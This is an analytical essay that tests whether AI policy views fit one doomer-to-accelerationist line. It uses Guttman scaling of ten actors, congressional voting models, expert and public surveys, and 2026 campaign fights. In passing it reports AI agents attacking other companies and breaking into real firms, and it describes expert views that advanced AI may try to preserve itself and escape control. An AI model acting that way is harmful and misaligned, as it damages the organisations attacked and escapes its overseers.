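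The G20 summit in the United States will soon provide another test of the bargaining explanation. Trump and Xi expected to meet there for a fourth time in 2026, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). If Trump puts the joint guardrails in writing with Xi but keeps similar promises out of the G20's common statement, that will support the explanation. If he signs both, his absence from the Paris Call will look more like an accident or a sign that he disliked Macron's text.

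### When an average position means nothing

Averaging the statements of Trump's government is an unreliable way to place it on the line, because the average depends on how often it speaks in each forum. Suppose an analyst scores each statement for caution from 0 to 10, and a government always scores 2 at home and 8 at summits. In a year with nine domestic speeches and one summit, its average is (9 × 2 + 8) / 10 = 2.6. The next year it gives nine domestic speeches again but attends four summits, and its average rises to (9 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 13, or about 3.8, although nobody in the government has changed their mind.

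An average is useful when people give slightly different answers to the same question in the same setting. If five officials told one committee that the government should have 20, 30, 30, 30 and 40 days to examine a model, 30 days would summarize their views well. An average is meaningless when the answers concern different questions, such as whether to regulate start-ups and whether to warn China about accidents.

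A single position on the line from doomer to accelerationist is misleading when a policy is conditional. A government might be willing to stop training frontier models if its rival stopped too, but otherwise race as hard as it could. Averaging the two gives a race at half speed, which this government would never choose because it would fall behind without getting the rival to stop. An analyst would describe the policy better by stating both options and the condition that decides between them. For the United States and military AI, the condition seems to be a matching promise from China. Nobody outside the talks has seen the wording of that promise, so nobody can yet say when the condition would be met.

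## The questions that separate these actors, and how badly one line fits their answers

People who place someone on the line from doomer to accelerationist expect that position to predict the person's answer to every AI policy question. Social scientists have been able to test such expectations since the 1940s, when Louis Guttman described the pattern that answers follow if they all reflect a single attitude.

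### Guttman's test

*Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur 2003) illustrates the pattern with political participation. Few people run for office, more go to party meetings, and far more vote. If these activities form a Guttman scale, everyone who runs for office also goes to meetings and votes, and everyone who goes to meetings votes. A researcher who knows how many of the three activities someone does can then say which ones.

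AI policy would form a Guttman scale if everyone who accepted a strong measure, such as a ban on superintelligence, also accepted every milder one. Real answers rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman used a score called the coefficient of reproducibility:

reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total answers)

An error is an answer that differs from what the person's position on the scale predicts. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, gives 0.90 as the customary minimum for the proportion of answers that are not errors. If ten people answered five questions each, up to five of their 50 answers could be errors.

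Researchers disagree about how to count errors. Suppose someone answers yes, no, yes, no to questions about four measures, ordered from most to least widely accepted. Guttman looked for the fewest changes that would make the answers fit, which here is one. But changing the second answer to yes gives a person who accepts three measures, while changing the third to no gives a person who accepts only one. *Stochastic Guttman Order* (Linacre, 1992) describes a stricter rule that avoids this ambiguity and that common statistics programs adopted. Under this rule, someone who says yes twice should have said it to the two most widely accepted measures, so this person has made two errors, a no in second place and a yes in third.

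A score of 0.90 is easier to reach than it sounds. Lopsided questions produce few errors because nearly everyone gives the same answer. A short list of questions can also raise the score. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, the stricter rule would give an average score of 0.75 with two questions and about 0.58 with six. In Linacre's simulations, where answers mostly followed one scale, the number of questions hardly mattered, but a wide spread of people raised the score. Including both a doomer and an accelerationist in the sample therefore raises the score somewhat.

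### Ten actors and six questions

The table gives ten actors' answers to the six policy questions, with the most widely accepted measure on the left. A blank means the actor has given no clear public answer. The last column counts errors by the stricter rule.

| Actor and date of statements | Rules on present harms | Compulsory testing | Export controls on China | Agreed slowdown | Limits on open weights | Ban on superintelligence | Errors |
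|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023–2025 | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | 0 |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | 0 |
| AI Now Institute, 2023–2025 | Yes | Yes | | | | | 0 |
| Amodei, June–December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Chinese government, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | | | | 0 |
| Buterin, 2025–2026 | Yes | | | Split | No | | 0 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | | | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
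| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Yes | | No | | No | No | 0 |
| Trump at home, 2025–2026 | | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Andreessen, 2023 | No | No | | No | No | No | 0 |
| Yes answers | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 4 |

The Future of Life Institute represents the doomers. In open letters, it called for audits, liability and a pause, and later for a ban on superintelligence. Andreessen represents the accelerationists. In June 2023 he wrote that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and in his manifesto that October he named both "tech ethics" and "existential risk" as enemies.

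Several other answers are matters of judgement. Amodei has proposed no special rule for open-weight models, but he would let the government block a release and make developers guard their models' parameters. Aschenbrenner wants the parameters of the most capable models guarded like military secrets, so both count as a yes. On present harms, Amodei counts as a yes because he wants to stop the government buying Americans' personal data in bulk, and Buterin does because he supports liability. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements but reject export controls along with other nonproliferation measures. They also oppose licences to build powerful AI, so they would presumably oppose a ban on building it.

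China's first two answers come from rules that took effect in August 2023, which forbid discrimination and require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. The table gives Trump no answer on present harms because his record is mixed. In 2025 he signed a law against publishing intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, but has also fought state laws on discrimination by algorithms. A careful reader of the same statements could fill in a few cells differently.

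### Counting the errors

Aschenbrenner answered four of the questions and said yes to two. If he fitted the line, he would have said yes to export controls and an agreed slowdown, the most widely accepted of the four. He actually wants export controls and closely guarded models, which makes two errors. Trump's only yes should have gone to compulsory testing, but it went to export controls, which makes two more. Six questions and ten actors would give 60 answers, but only 38 cells have a yes or a no:

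1 − 4/38 = 34/38 ≈ 0.89

The line from doomer to accelerationist just misses the customary minimum score, but it passes by Guttman's own method. Changing one answer each for Aschenbrenner and Trump makes both fit, which gives a score of 1 − 2/38, or about 0.95. Moving the open-weight question ahead of the slowdown question would make Aschenbrenner fit without any change and raise the score to 0.97. These figures illustrate how the test works but don't measure the debate, since the ten actors are not a random sample and the same answers can pass or fail depending on the counting rule.

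The score also changes a lot with the choice of actors and questions, even when nobody's opinion changes. Four of the ten actors gave only yeses or only noes, so they would fit any order of the questions. Without their 14 answers, the score falls to 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83. Keeping all ten actors and adding a seventh question to which everyone would surely say yes, such as whether doctors may use AI at all, raises the score to 1 − 4/48, or about 0.92.

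CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis* allows for questions that most actors answer the same way by comparing the line's score with guessing. Someone who guessed the more common answer to each question in the table would be right 6 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 26 times out of 38. Someone who used the line would be right 34 times, avoiding 8 of the guesser's 12 mistakes, for a second score of about 0.67. The usual minimum for this score is about 0.60. At least for these ten actors, then, knowing how many measures an actor supports does help to guess which ones.

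Removing the question on export controls leaves 32 answers and two errors, for a score of 1 − 2/32, or about 0.94. Removing the question on open-weight models instead has the same effect. Removing both leaves 26 answers, all of which fit.

Those two questions are about who may have the technology, while the other four are about how much its developers should hold back. Measures that hold developers back form a natural ladder. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes one that Amodei drew up for agreements between the United States and its adversaries. The easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. Each step requires a government to give up a little more of the same freedom. Export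 controls have no obvious place on such a ladder, because the government that imposes them is mainly restricting someone else.

A good overall score can easily hide a conflict between two particular questions. Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos (2026), in *Guttman error graphs*, built colour maps that show the errors for each pair of questions. One of their simulated scales had five questions and a strong overall score. Some of its pairs produced no errors, but in the worst pair, errors were 67 per cent as common as they would be if the two answers were unrelated.

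### A critic and a hawk who cannot share an order

Compulsory testing and export controls each have four supporters out of six in the table. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei saying that policies including these two had "a common-sense appeal" across the political spectrum. But Amodei is the only one of the ten to have publicly supported both.

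China requires testing and opposes export controls, while Trump does the reverse. If testing comes before export controls in the order, Trump's answers produce two errors and China's produce none. Swapping the two questions moves both errors to China. Moving the columns elsewhere doesn't help, because one of these questions must still come before the other.

China has an obvious reason to oppose controls aimed at China, so its answer may have little to do with its general attitude to AI. An American critic could give the same answers for different reasons, rejecting export controls on Narayanan and Kapoor's grounds but wanting the strict testing that the AI Now Institute demands. This critic would be stricter than Trump about companies and more relaxed about China, so an ordering along the line that fit one of them would misplace the other.

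### The same answers from opposite beliefs

Guttman's test compares policies only with one another. The line is also supposed to show how dangerous an actor thinks AI is, which takes a separate comparison:

| Fear of losing control of AI | Actors | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Future of Life Institute, Barnett and Scher, Amodei, Buterin, Aschenbrenner | 15 of 19 |
| Slight or none | AI Now Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, Trump, Andreessen | 4 of 16 |

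This comparison leaves out China because its officials describe different dangers to different audiences. Among the other nine actors, those who fear losing control of AI said yes 79 per cent of the time and the rest 25 per cent, so fear is clearly related to policy. There are exceptions, though. The AI Now Institute said yes to every question it answered, even though it doubts that AI will take over. Aschenbrenner finds that prospect terrifying but said yes only half the time.

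A hawk's answers can even fit the scale perfectly and still put her in the wrong place. A senator who puts P(doom) at 20 per cent but votes for racing might support rules on present harms, compulsory testing and export controls, and reject the other three measures. A colleague who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, but worries about hackers and China, could give the same six answers. Anyone who inferred their beliefs from their shared position would be wrong about at least one of them.

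Real hawks reason like the senator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that self-improving AI might rewrite itself into something its human operators could no longer understand or influence. It then turns to "Why the AI race can't slow down".

People can also want a slowdown without sharing the doomers' fear. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that pacing can help us get powerful AI sooner by avoiding setbacks, and sums up the case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the researchers who warn of doom are sincere, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. He still wants the law to restrain their employers.

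### Questions and rows that need dividing

The table lists Buterin as "split" on an agreed slowdown because he wants an emergency brake on the world's computing power but also wants vaccines and secure software as soon as possible. A plain yes would suggest he wants to delay the vaccines, and a plain no would leave out the emergency brake.

Two questions would describe Buterin better than one. The first is whether rivals should agree to slow the training of the most powerful general models, and the second is whether they should also slow tools that mainly protect people. He would say yes to the first, at least in an emergency, and no to the second. Many doomers probably would too, so the single question makes them look further from him than they are. The 2023 pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so its signatories could have supported a crash programme on air filters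 without contradicting themselves.

Buterin's clearer answer makes the line fit worse, however. He would accept a slowdown of general models but opposes limits on open weights, and Aschenbrenner holds the opposite view on both. Moving the open-weight question forward removed Aschenbrenner's errors, but it would now give Buterin two. The line seemed to fit better than it does partly because a badly worded question left Buterin out of the count.

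Even the question about general models combines two things, since someone may want developers to be able to slow down without wanting them to do so yet. In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit if developers were able to slow or temporarily stop frontier work. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The laboratory employees who signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement wanted much the same. By September, Amodei was asking companies to start slowing down. The table gives him a yes because of this later position, but his cell might have been blank in a table drawn up in June.

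Governments may need a separate row for each forum. Trump's row covers what he has said and done at home, including American export rules. In Shenzhen he accepted "joint guardrails" with China. Recording that in the same row, as a yes to an agreed slowdown, would give him two yeses instead of one, as many as Aschenbrenner, though he had offered Americans nothing new and guardrails may not slow anyone down. A separate row for his talks with Xi would be mostly blank, but it would avoid attributing to him a mixture of views he has never expressed in one place. France in November 2023 would need one row for Bletchley and another for Brussels.

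### What the actors disagree about

According to van Schuur, some researchers treat errors on a Guttman scale as random noise, and others as signs that people differ in more than one respect. Noise is a reasonable explanation when survey respondents hurry through a form, but it can hardly explain the answers of Aschenbrenner, who wrote a long series of essays about them. At least five disagreements separate these actors, and most have little to do with how frightened they are.

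Aschenbrenner disagrees with Barnett and Scher about whether a rival's lead is worse than losing control of AI. All three support chip controls, but Aschenbrenner would use the time gained to win, while Barnett and Scher would use it to help stop everyone. All four errors in the table come from this disagreement. Aschenbrenner and Trump both support measures that hold China back and reject ones that would hold the United States back.

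People who fear both outcomes may still disagree about whether rivals would keep a deal. Aschenbrenner doubts it, while Amodei is more hopeful about modest agreements. ABC News quotes Amodei's argument that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little of its strategic advantage, as when the Cold War powers capped their missiles but kept enough to deter each other. On 30 November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he opposed an American pause but thought the world should try for one that included China, though the chances were "very low". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that Amodei would want the pause to be verifiable. He seems to no longer consider a pause undesirable, at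 least if it is global, but to still think it largely infeasible.

Amodei also thinks a slowdown could happen without a treaty. Democracies would constrain China with export and security measures, and China would limit its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party's rule. Export controls would then be part of a slowdown, which is another reason they are hard to place on a ladder. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agrees with him about the controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial approach to China is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Two people can support the same controls while disagreeing about whether they make an agreement more likely.

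None of the six questions covers whether a worried company gains useful influence by building frontier models. Amodei and the Future of Life Institute gave the same answer to three of the four questions they both answered, and differed only on the ban. Yet Amodei runs one of the companies that the institute asked to stop in its pause letter. Some new evidence supports his side. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reports. OpenAI has only made a promise so far, and might have made it anyway after its agents attacked other companies.

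Views on open-weight models depend heavily on whether people think defenders can keep up with attackers. Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about defence, so they worry more about a few companies keeping a model to themselves than about attackers getting it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same dispute in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does, with attackers and defenders taking turns to get ahead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible and compares it to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years. He adds that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

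Finally, actors disagree about whom to protect first. The AI Now Institute starts with people whom employers, landlords and the police already treat unfairly, while Barnett and Scher start with everyone who would die if AI escaped control. Someone who accepts that both groups matter may still have to choose which law to pass this year.

Koçak and colleagues can help identify which of these disputes more evidence might settle. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from the podcast, 209 of them about existential risk. On that topic, opposing guests mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one technology podcast may not be typical, and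 they discussed dangers more than laws.

By the same reasoning, disputes about treaties, influence and defence are at least partly open to evidence. Inspectors can try to find hidden data centres, and researchers can record how quickly organisations fix their software. Evidence is less likely to settle how bad a rival's victory would be compared with extinction, or whose harms should come first. The podcast gives an example from another topic. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute figures from Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, showing that artificial companions reduced loneliness, but he doubted that a relationship with one was the kind of good people should be measuring.

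### The question that repairs most errors

If only one question could be added to the six, it should be whether a rival state leading in AI would be worse than a higher risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner's case for racing and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" both imply a yes. Suppose the two form a group with its own order of measures, in which export controls come first, then limits on open weights, then everything else. Aschenbrenner supports the first two and Trump supports only the first, so both fit. The other eight, including Buterin with his clearer answer on slowing general models, still fit the original order, so this grouping removes all four errors.

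None of the other disagreements does as well at correcting the errors in the table. A question about treaties would separate Aschenbrenner from the rest, but Trump has made agreements with Xi and would probably still clash with China over testing and export controls. A question about defence would separate Aschenbrenner from Buterin but leave the clash between Trump and China. A question about influence at the frontier wouldn't correct any errors, because none of them involves it.

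A question chosen after seeing the errors has an unfair advantage, especially when only two rows contain errors. A fairer test would put the question to new actors, such as members of Congress who have voted on both chip exports and safety testing. The question would also leave the AI Now Institute misplaced. The table shows no errors for it, but placing it beside the doomers gives a false idea of what it fears. Correcting that would require asking whose harms it puts first.

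## How much of the debate one line still describes

Each question added to the line from doomer to accelerationist helps describe a few actors more accurately but makes the scheme harder to use. A reporter with one clause to introduce Geoffrey Hinton or Marc Andreessen can't list six policy answers, and a reader who sees "doomer" or "accelerationist" will guess most of those answers correctly. Aschenbrenner, Buterin and Gebru also attract attention partly because their views are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how well the line fits the thousands of engineers, officials and voters who have opinions on AI.

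The line can also predict what people do without describing how they think. Politicians vote yes or no on bills that someone else drafted, and their parties expect loyalty, so people with quite different worries may end up on just two sides. Political scientists have spent decades measuring how far this has happened in the US Congress.

### One dimension in Congress

*Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) analysed more than ten million individual decisions from the recorded votes of both houses between 1789 and 1985, leaving out near-unanimous votes. In the simplest version of the model, each legislator has a position on a line, and so do the two possible outcomes of each vote. A legislator usually votes for the nearer outcome. The point halfway between the outcomes therefore separates the expected yes votes from the expected no votes, and most unexpected votes should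 come from legislators near it. A computer adjusts all the positions until they fit the votes as well as possible. The result resembles a Guttman scale with an allowance for chance.

One dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the decisions. A second added about three percentage points, and after the Second World War it mainly separated northerners from southerners over civil rights. Politicians' positions lined up even on subjects with no obvious connection. In the 1980s, a politician's support for a higher minimum wage was a fairly reliable predictor of opposition to MX missiles.

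Eighty per cent is less impressive because many votes are lopsided. As with the ten AI actors, the line has to predict better than always guessing the more common answer, which would be right 60 per cent of the time in a 60–40 vote.

The fit in Congress later improved, reaching 90 per cent or better for several Congresses up to the early 2010s, according to Voteview, the website that publishes the scores. But Poole and Rosenthal object when scholars cite them as saying that Congress is largely one-dimensional. According to Voteview Blog's *The Collapse of the Voting Structure* (2017), they found that two dimensions fitted best for the first 99 Congresses, and that the second faded over the 20 years to 2017. As late as the 1990s, both parties had factions for and against abortion rights. Once the parties had taken opposite sides on nearly everything, one line predicted nearly every vote, though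 according to the blog it was hard to say what "liberal-conservative" still meant.

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, doubt that such a fit shows how many separate opinions legislators have. They simulated legislatures with a known number of dimensions. When the two parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, the standard methods found one or two dimensions, whether the real number was one or fifteen.

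Suppose two parties are the same size. In one, 90 per cent of members support compulsory AI testing and 90 per cent support export controls, while in the other 10 per cent support each. Inside each party, the two opinions are unrelated. Someone who knows a member's answer on testing can still guess their answer on export controls correctly 82 per cent of the time by assuming it is the same (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But someone who knows the member's party learns nothing more about their view on export controls from their answer on testing. Aldrich and colleagues therefore recommend analysing each party separately. When they did this for the Senate since 1945, they found fairly weak evidence for a small number of dimensions.

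Some apparent exceptions to the line come from misreading votes. University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* describes work by Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis on the House from 1889 to 2022. Standard methods rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies between 56th and 187th most liberal, probably because they sometimes vote against their own party's bills for being too timid. These protest votes make up 1 to 3 per cent of the total. When Fowler and Lewis allowed for them, the same legislators were six of the seven most liberal. A safety group that rejects an AI bill for being too weak might likewise seem to agree with Andreessen.

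If Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides on AI, one line may soon predict their votes very well. But The American Conservative considers AI a rare important issue on which politicians and voters are still making up their minds. Surveys are therefore a better guide to what people think now.

### Two clusters of experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and its risks. They also said when people should build AI that is better at research than the best human scientists: never, eventually, soon, or as fast as possible.

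The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any AI that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself and might escape control. The clusters also matched how soon people wanted the technology, as we would expect if views fell along a single line from doomer to accelerationist. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that we can always switch AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it.

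Fifty-seven per cent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. This answer had little connection with the others and belonged to neither cluster. The clusters also overlapped. Seventy-seven per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, and the overlap suggests that many experts are somewhere in the middle.

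The survey can't show how common the two views are, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, but at that level one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The survey had no questions on chips, hiring software or treaties, so it can't show whether the clusters extend to policies other than speed.

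Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety research. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who had studied such ideas worried more, though this may be partly because people who were already worried had more reason to study them.

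Koçak and colleagues, who analysed arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, also found two sides, but the sides disagreed about something different in each debate:

| Debate | What divides optimists from pessimists | Opposing pairs that really contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Whether engineers design AI's behaviour or it emerges unforeseen | 82% |
| Jobs | Whether new work will replace old work, as it has before | 37% |
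| Relationships | Whether AI companions add to human contact or replace it | 26% |

For the last column, each optimistic conclusion was paired with each pessimistic one, and language models judged whether one person could hold both. One person usually couldn't hold both conclusions about extinction, but three-quarters of the pairs about relationships didn't directly contradict each other. The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" come from the argument about extinction, where opinion also looks most like two camps.

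Someone could be an optimist in one debate and a pessimist in another. An economist might think that engineers can keep AI under control and still expect it to destroy jobs faster than new ones appear. Koçak and colleagues compared opponents within each debate, so they can't say how often a guest's views mix optimism and pessimism in this way. They also wrote the three contrasts themselves, after language models had sorted the arguments, and other readers might have summarised the arguments differently.

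### What fear predicts among the public

Ordinary people can fit on a line without being at either end. In Niskanen Center's *Moderate voters matter* (2023), Fowler reports that most Americans' political views fall on a left-right continuum, between the opinions of the two parties' elites. The equivalent for AI would be a public whose support for restrictions rises steadily with its fear of AI.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 for *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans, including a ban on AI smarter than humans. Differences in perceived risk therefore accounted for about 36 and 41 per cent of the differences in support, which is a lot for a survey. People who wanted a slowdown also tended to want bans. Trust made a smaller difference.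 Among people who saw the same risk, those who trusted government more wanted more restrictions, and those who trusted AI more wanted fewer.

The risk score averaged four worries: human extinction, and harm to oneself, to Americans and to future generations. A doomer and an AI ethics critic could therefore get the same score. But people who scored high on one worry usually scored high on the others, so what separates Gebru from Yudkowsky may matter little to most of the public. The data are also old, collected three years before AI agents started breaking into real companies.

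*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a more recent survey, which covers who should make the rules. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States each compared nine pairs of imaginary regulations. Every regulation aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, which made it possible to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Aiming at safety rather than innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation, about four times the effect of either of the other features.

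| Choice | Does seeing AI as risky predict it? | Other attitudes that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Yes | Seeing AI as unpredictable, or expecting it to harm oneself |
| Governments or firms | Hardly | Trust in one's government |
| International or national rules | Hardly | Support for international cooperation in general |

People who saw AI as risky were also more likely to say that it needs any regulation. So fear predicts how cautious people want the rules to be, as the line from doomer to accelerationist implies, but not who they think should write the rules or how far the rules should reach. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of these three choices.

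A comparison by social class fits the line even less well. People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than people with none of these, by about 8.5 percentage points. They also preferred government over company control more strongly, by about the same amount. If the line held, people who are less cautious about AI would want less government control.

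Lundgren and Tallberg gave people only two options for each feature of a regulation, and none of the regulations involved a pause, a ban or export controls. Nearly 40 per cent of the sample failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results. Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

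### Four fights of 2026

In the American elections, campaign money divided people more neatly than surveys do. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs (political action committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates) that had backing from OpenAI and Andreessen's firm and set out to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Their main network, Leading the Future, faced a rival, Public First, which supports regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) on one congressional candidate in New York, Alex Bores.

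Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost his primary in June. Before the vote, Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* that Bores's proposals were well within what many people in the industry consider acceptable. Leicht argues that a contest between two rich networks turns a complicated issue into "a binary for-or-against". In this fight the coalitions did follow the line from doomer to accelerationist, but partly because donors had funded two sides, and the accelerationists made Bores, a moderate, one of their main targets.

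The industry had less success in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The losses are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because Democrats did well overall. Sledge also found that only 5 per cent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

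The line describes the dispute over state laws less well. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although an override for accelerationists combined with audits for safety advocates ought to appeal to everyone near the middle of the line. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

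These opponents objected to different parts of the bill, though together they look like the cautious half of the line. Tougher audits might have won over the safety group, but the consumer advocates would still have lost their state laws. The advocates might have accepted a bill that kept those laws and dropped the audits, which would have left the safety group dissatisfied.

On the American right, the line describes policy positions better than the reasons for them. The American Conservative puts Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis among the sceptics, Sacks and Andreessen among the optimists, and Senator Ted Cruz in between. The sceptics tend to want limits on data centres and on children's access to chatbots, and the optimists want to override state laws. Those in between usually side with the optimists but make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for electricity.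 The sceptics are not doomers in the usual sense, however, because their reasons have more to do with jobs, families and the power of technology companies than with extinction.

Two issues divide people within these camps. Some sceptics and some optimists support the government taking shares in AI companies, and others in both camps oppose it. Chip exports divide people who otherwise welcome AI. Sacks and Jensen Huang favour selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks that worry about China, oppose it. The magazine still considers its three camps "a useful heuristic", which seems fair except for predicting views on chips.

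September's argument over a slowdown followed the line better than it followed party politics. Sanders and Bannon agree about little else, but both wanted stronger oversight of AI, while Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a slowdown. The coalitions changed when the question was who should control the slowdown. Karpf disliked Amodei's plan because it left companies too much influence, and Trent objected that it would help leading companies protect their position. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle*, point out that standard methods go wrong when people at opposite extremes give the same answer for conflicting reasons. A simple vote on Amodei's plan, for example, would have counted Karpf and Trent as allies.

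### What the labels cost

The campaign against Bores shows how a label can turn a possible ally into an enemy. Leicht, who wants AI to advance quickly, told accelerationists that he expected a typical Democrat from a safe seat to be much more hostile to AI in 2028 than Bores's proposals are. If he is right, Leading the Future's heavy spending against Bores made its own position worse. Bores told Sledge that the money had helped draw attention to AI.

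Labels also let people dismiss an argument without answering it. Huang's claim that export controls help Huawei could be true even though Huang sells chips and belongs with the accelerationists. Coxon's claim that competition will eventually make a lab cut corners could be true whatever label people give Coxon. Koçak and colleagues worry that people who now disagree about forecasts and causes will start to treat their positions as part of their identity. People would then be less likely to change their minds when a forecast failed.

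Some useful policies belong to neither pole. For example, small water companies need money to repair their software before attackers have the best hacking models. Funding these repairs would not slow down any laboratory, so it does little for a doomer's main aim, and it would be a new government programme, which accelerationists rarely ask for. Leicht describes a related problem for people who spend years arguing that no law is necessary. They can't easily propose a good one, so when a serious incident makes politicians want a law, only other people's drafts will be available. Leicht would like accelerationists to support help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies while they still have influence.

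This argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has measured how much harm the labels do. The June bill might have failed even without super PACs, because its opponents had substantive objections to its contents. Labels also help voters who don't have time to read a candidate's AI policy. They do more harm when the people writing laws rely on them.

### A dimension for every exception

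The best argument for keeping the single line is that anyone can account for the actors who don't fit it by adding more dimensions. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, enough to put each of ten actors in a separate category. Such a scheme could describe all ten perfectly and still not help us understand an eleventh.

Poole and Rosenthal decided how many dimensions to use by checking how much each one improved their predictions. A second dimension improved them by about three percentage points, so they kept it. They rejected a third because it would have improved them by only about one point in the Senate and required estimating 77,479 more numbers.

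In the AI debate, asking whether a rival's lead is worse than losing control removed every error from the scored table, but this question still needs testing on new people. The American right is a partial test. The question works for the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which welcome AI and want to keep chips from China. It doesn't explain Sacks and Huang, who also want America to stay ahead but think selling chips will help. Asking whether chip sales strengthen China would separate the two groups, but it would add another question to handle another exception.

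Lundgren and Tallberg's results are better evidence that relations between countries need their own dimension, because they found it among thousands of ordinary people and without looking for hawks. Similar evidence supports a separate dimension for who should control AI, since trust in government affected what people wanted independently of their fear of AI in both public surveys. Field's question about AI welfare is also separate from the rest, but none of the six policy questions depends on it, so a description of policy can leave it out for now.

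Congress may soon provide a better test. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. If the new members vote on audits, state laws and chip exports, researchers could analyse each party separately, as Aldrich and colleagues suggest. Chip controls and audits would be separate issues if, within each party, members who voted for chip controls were no more likely than other members to vote for audits, even if a single line predicted 90 per cent of the votes.
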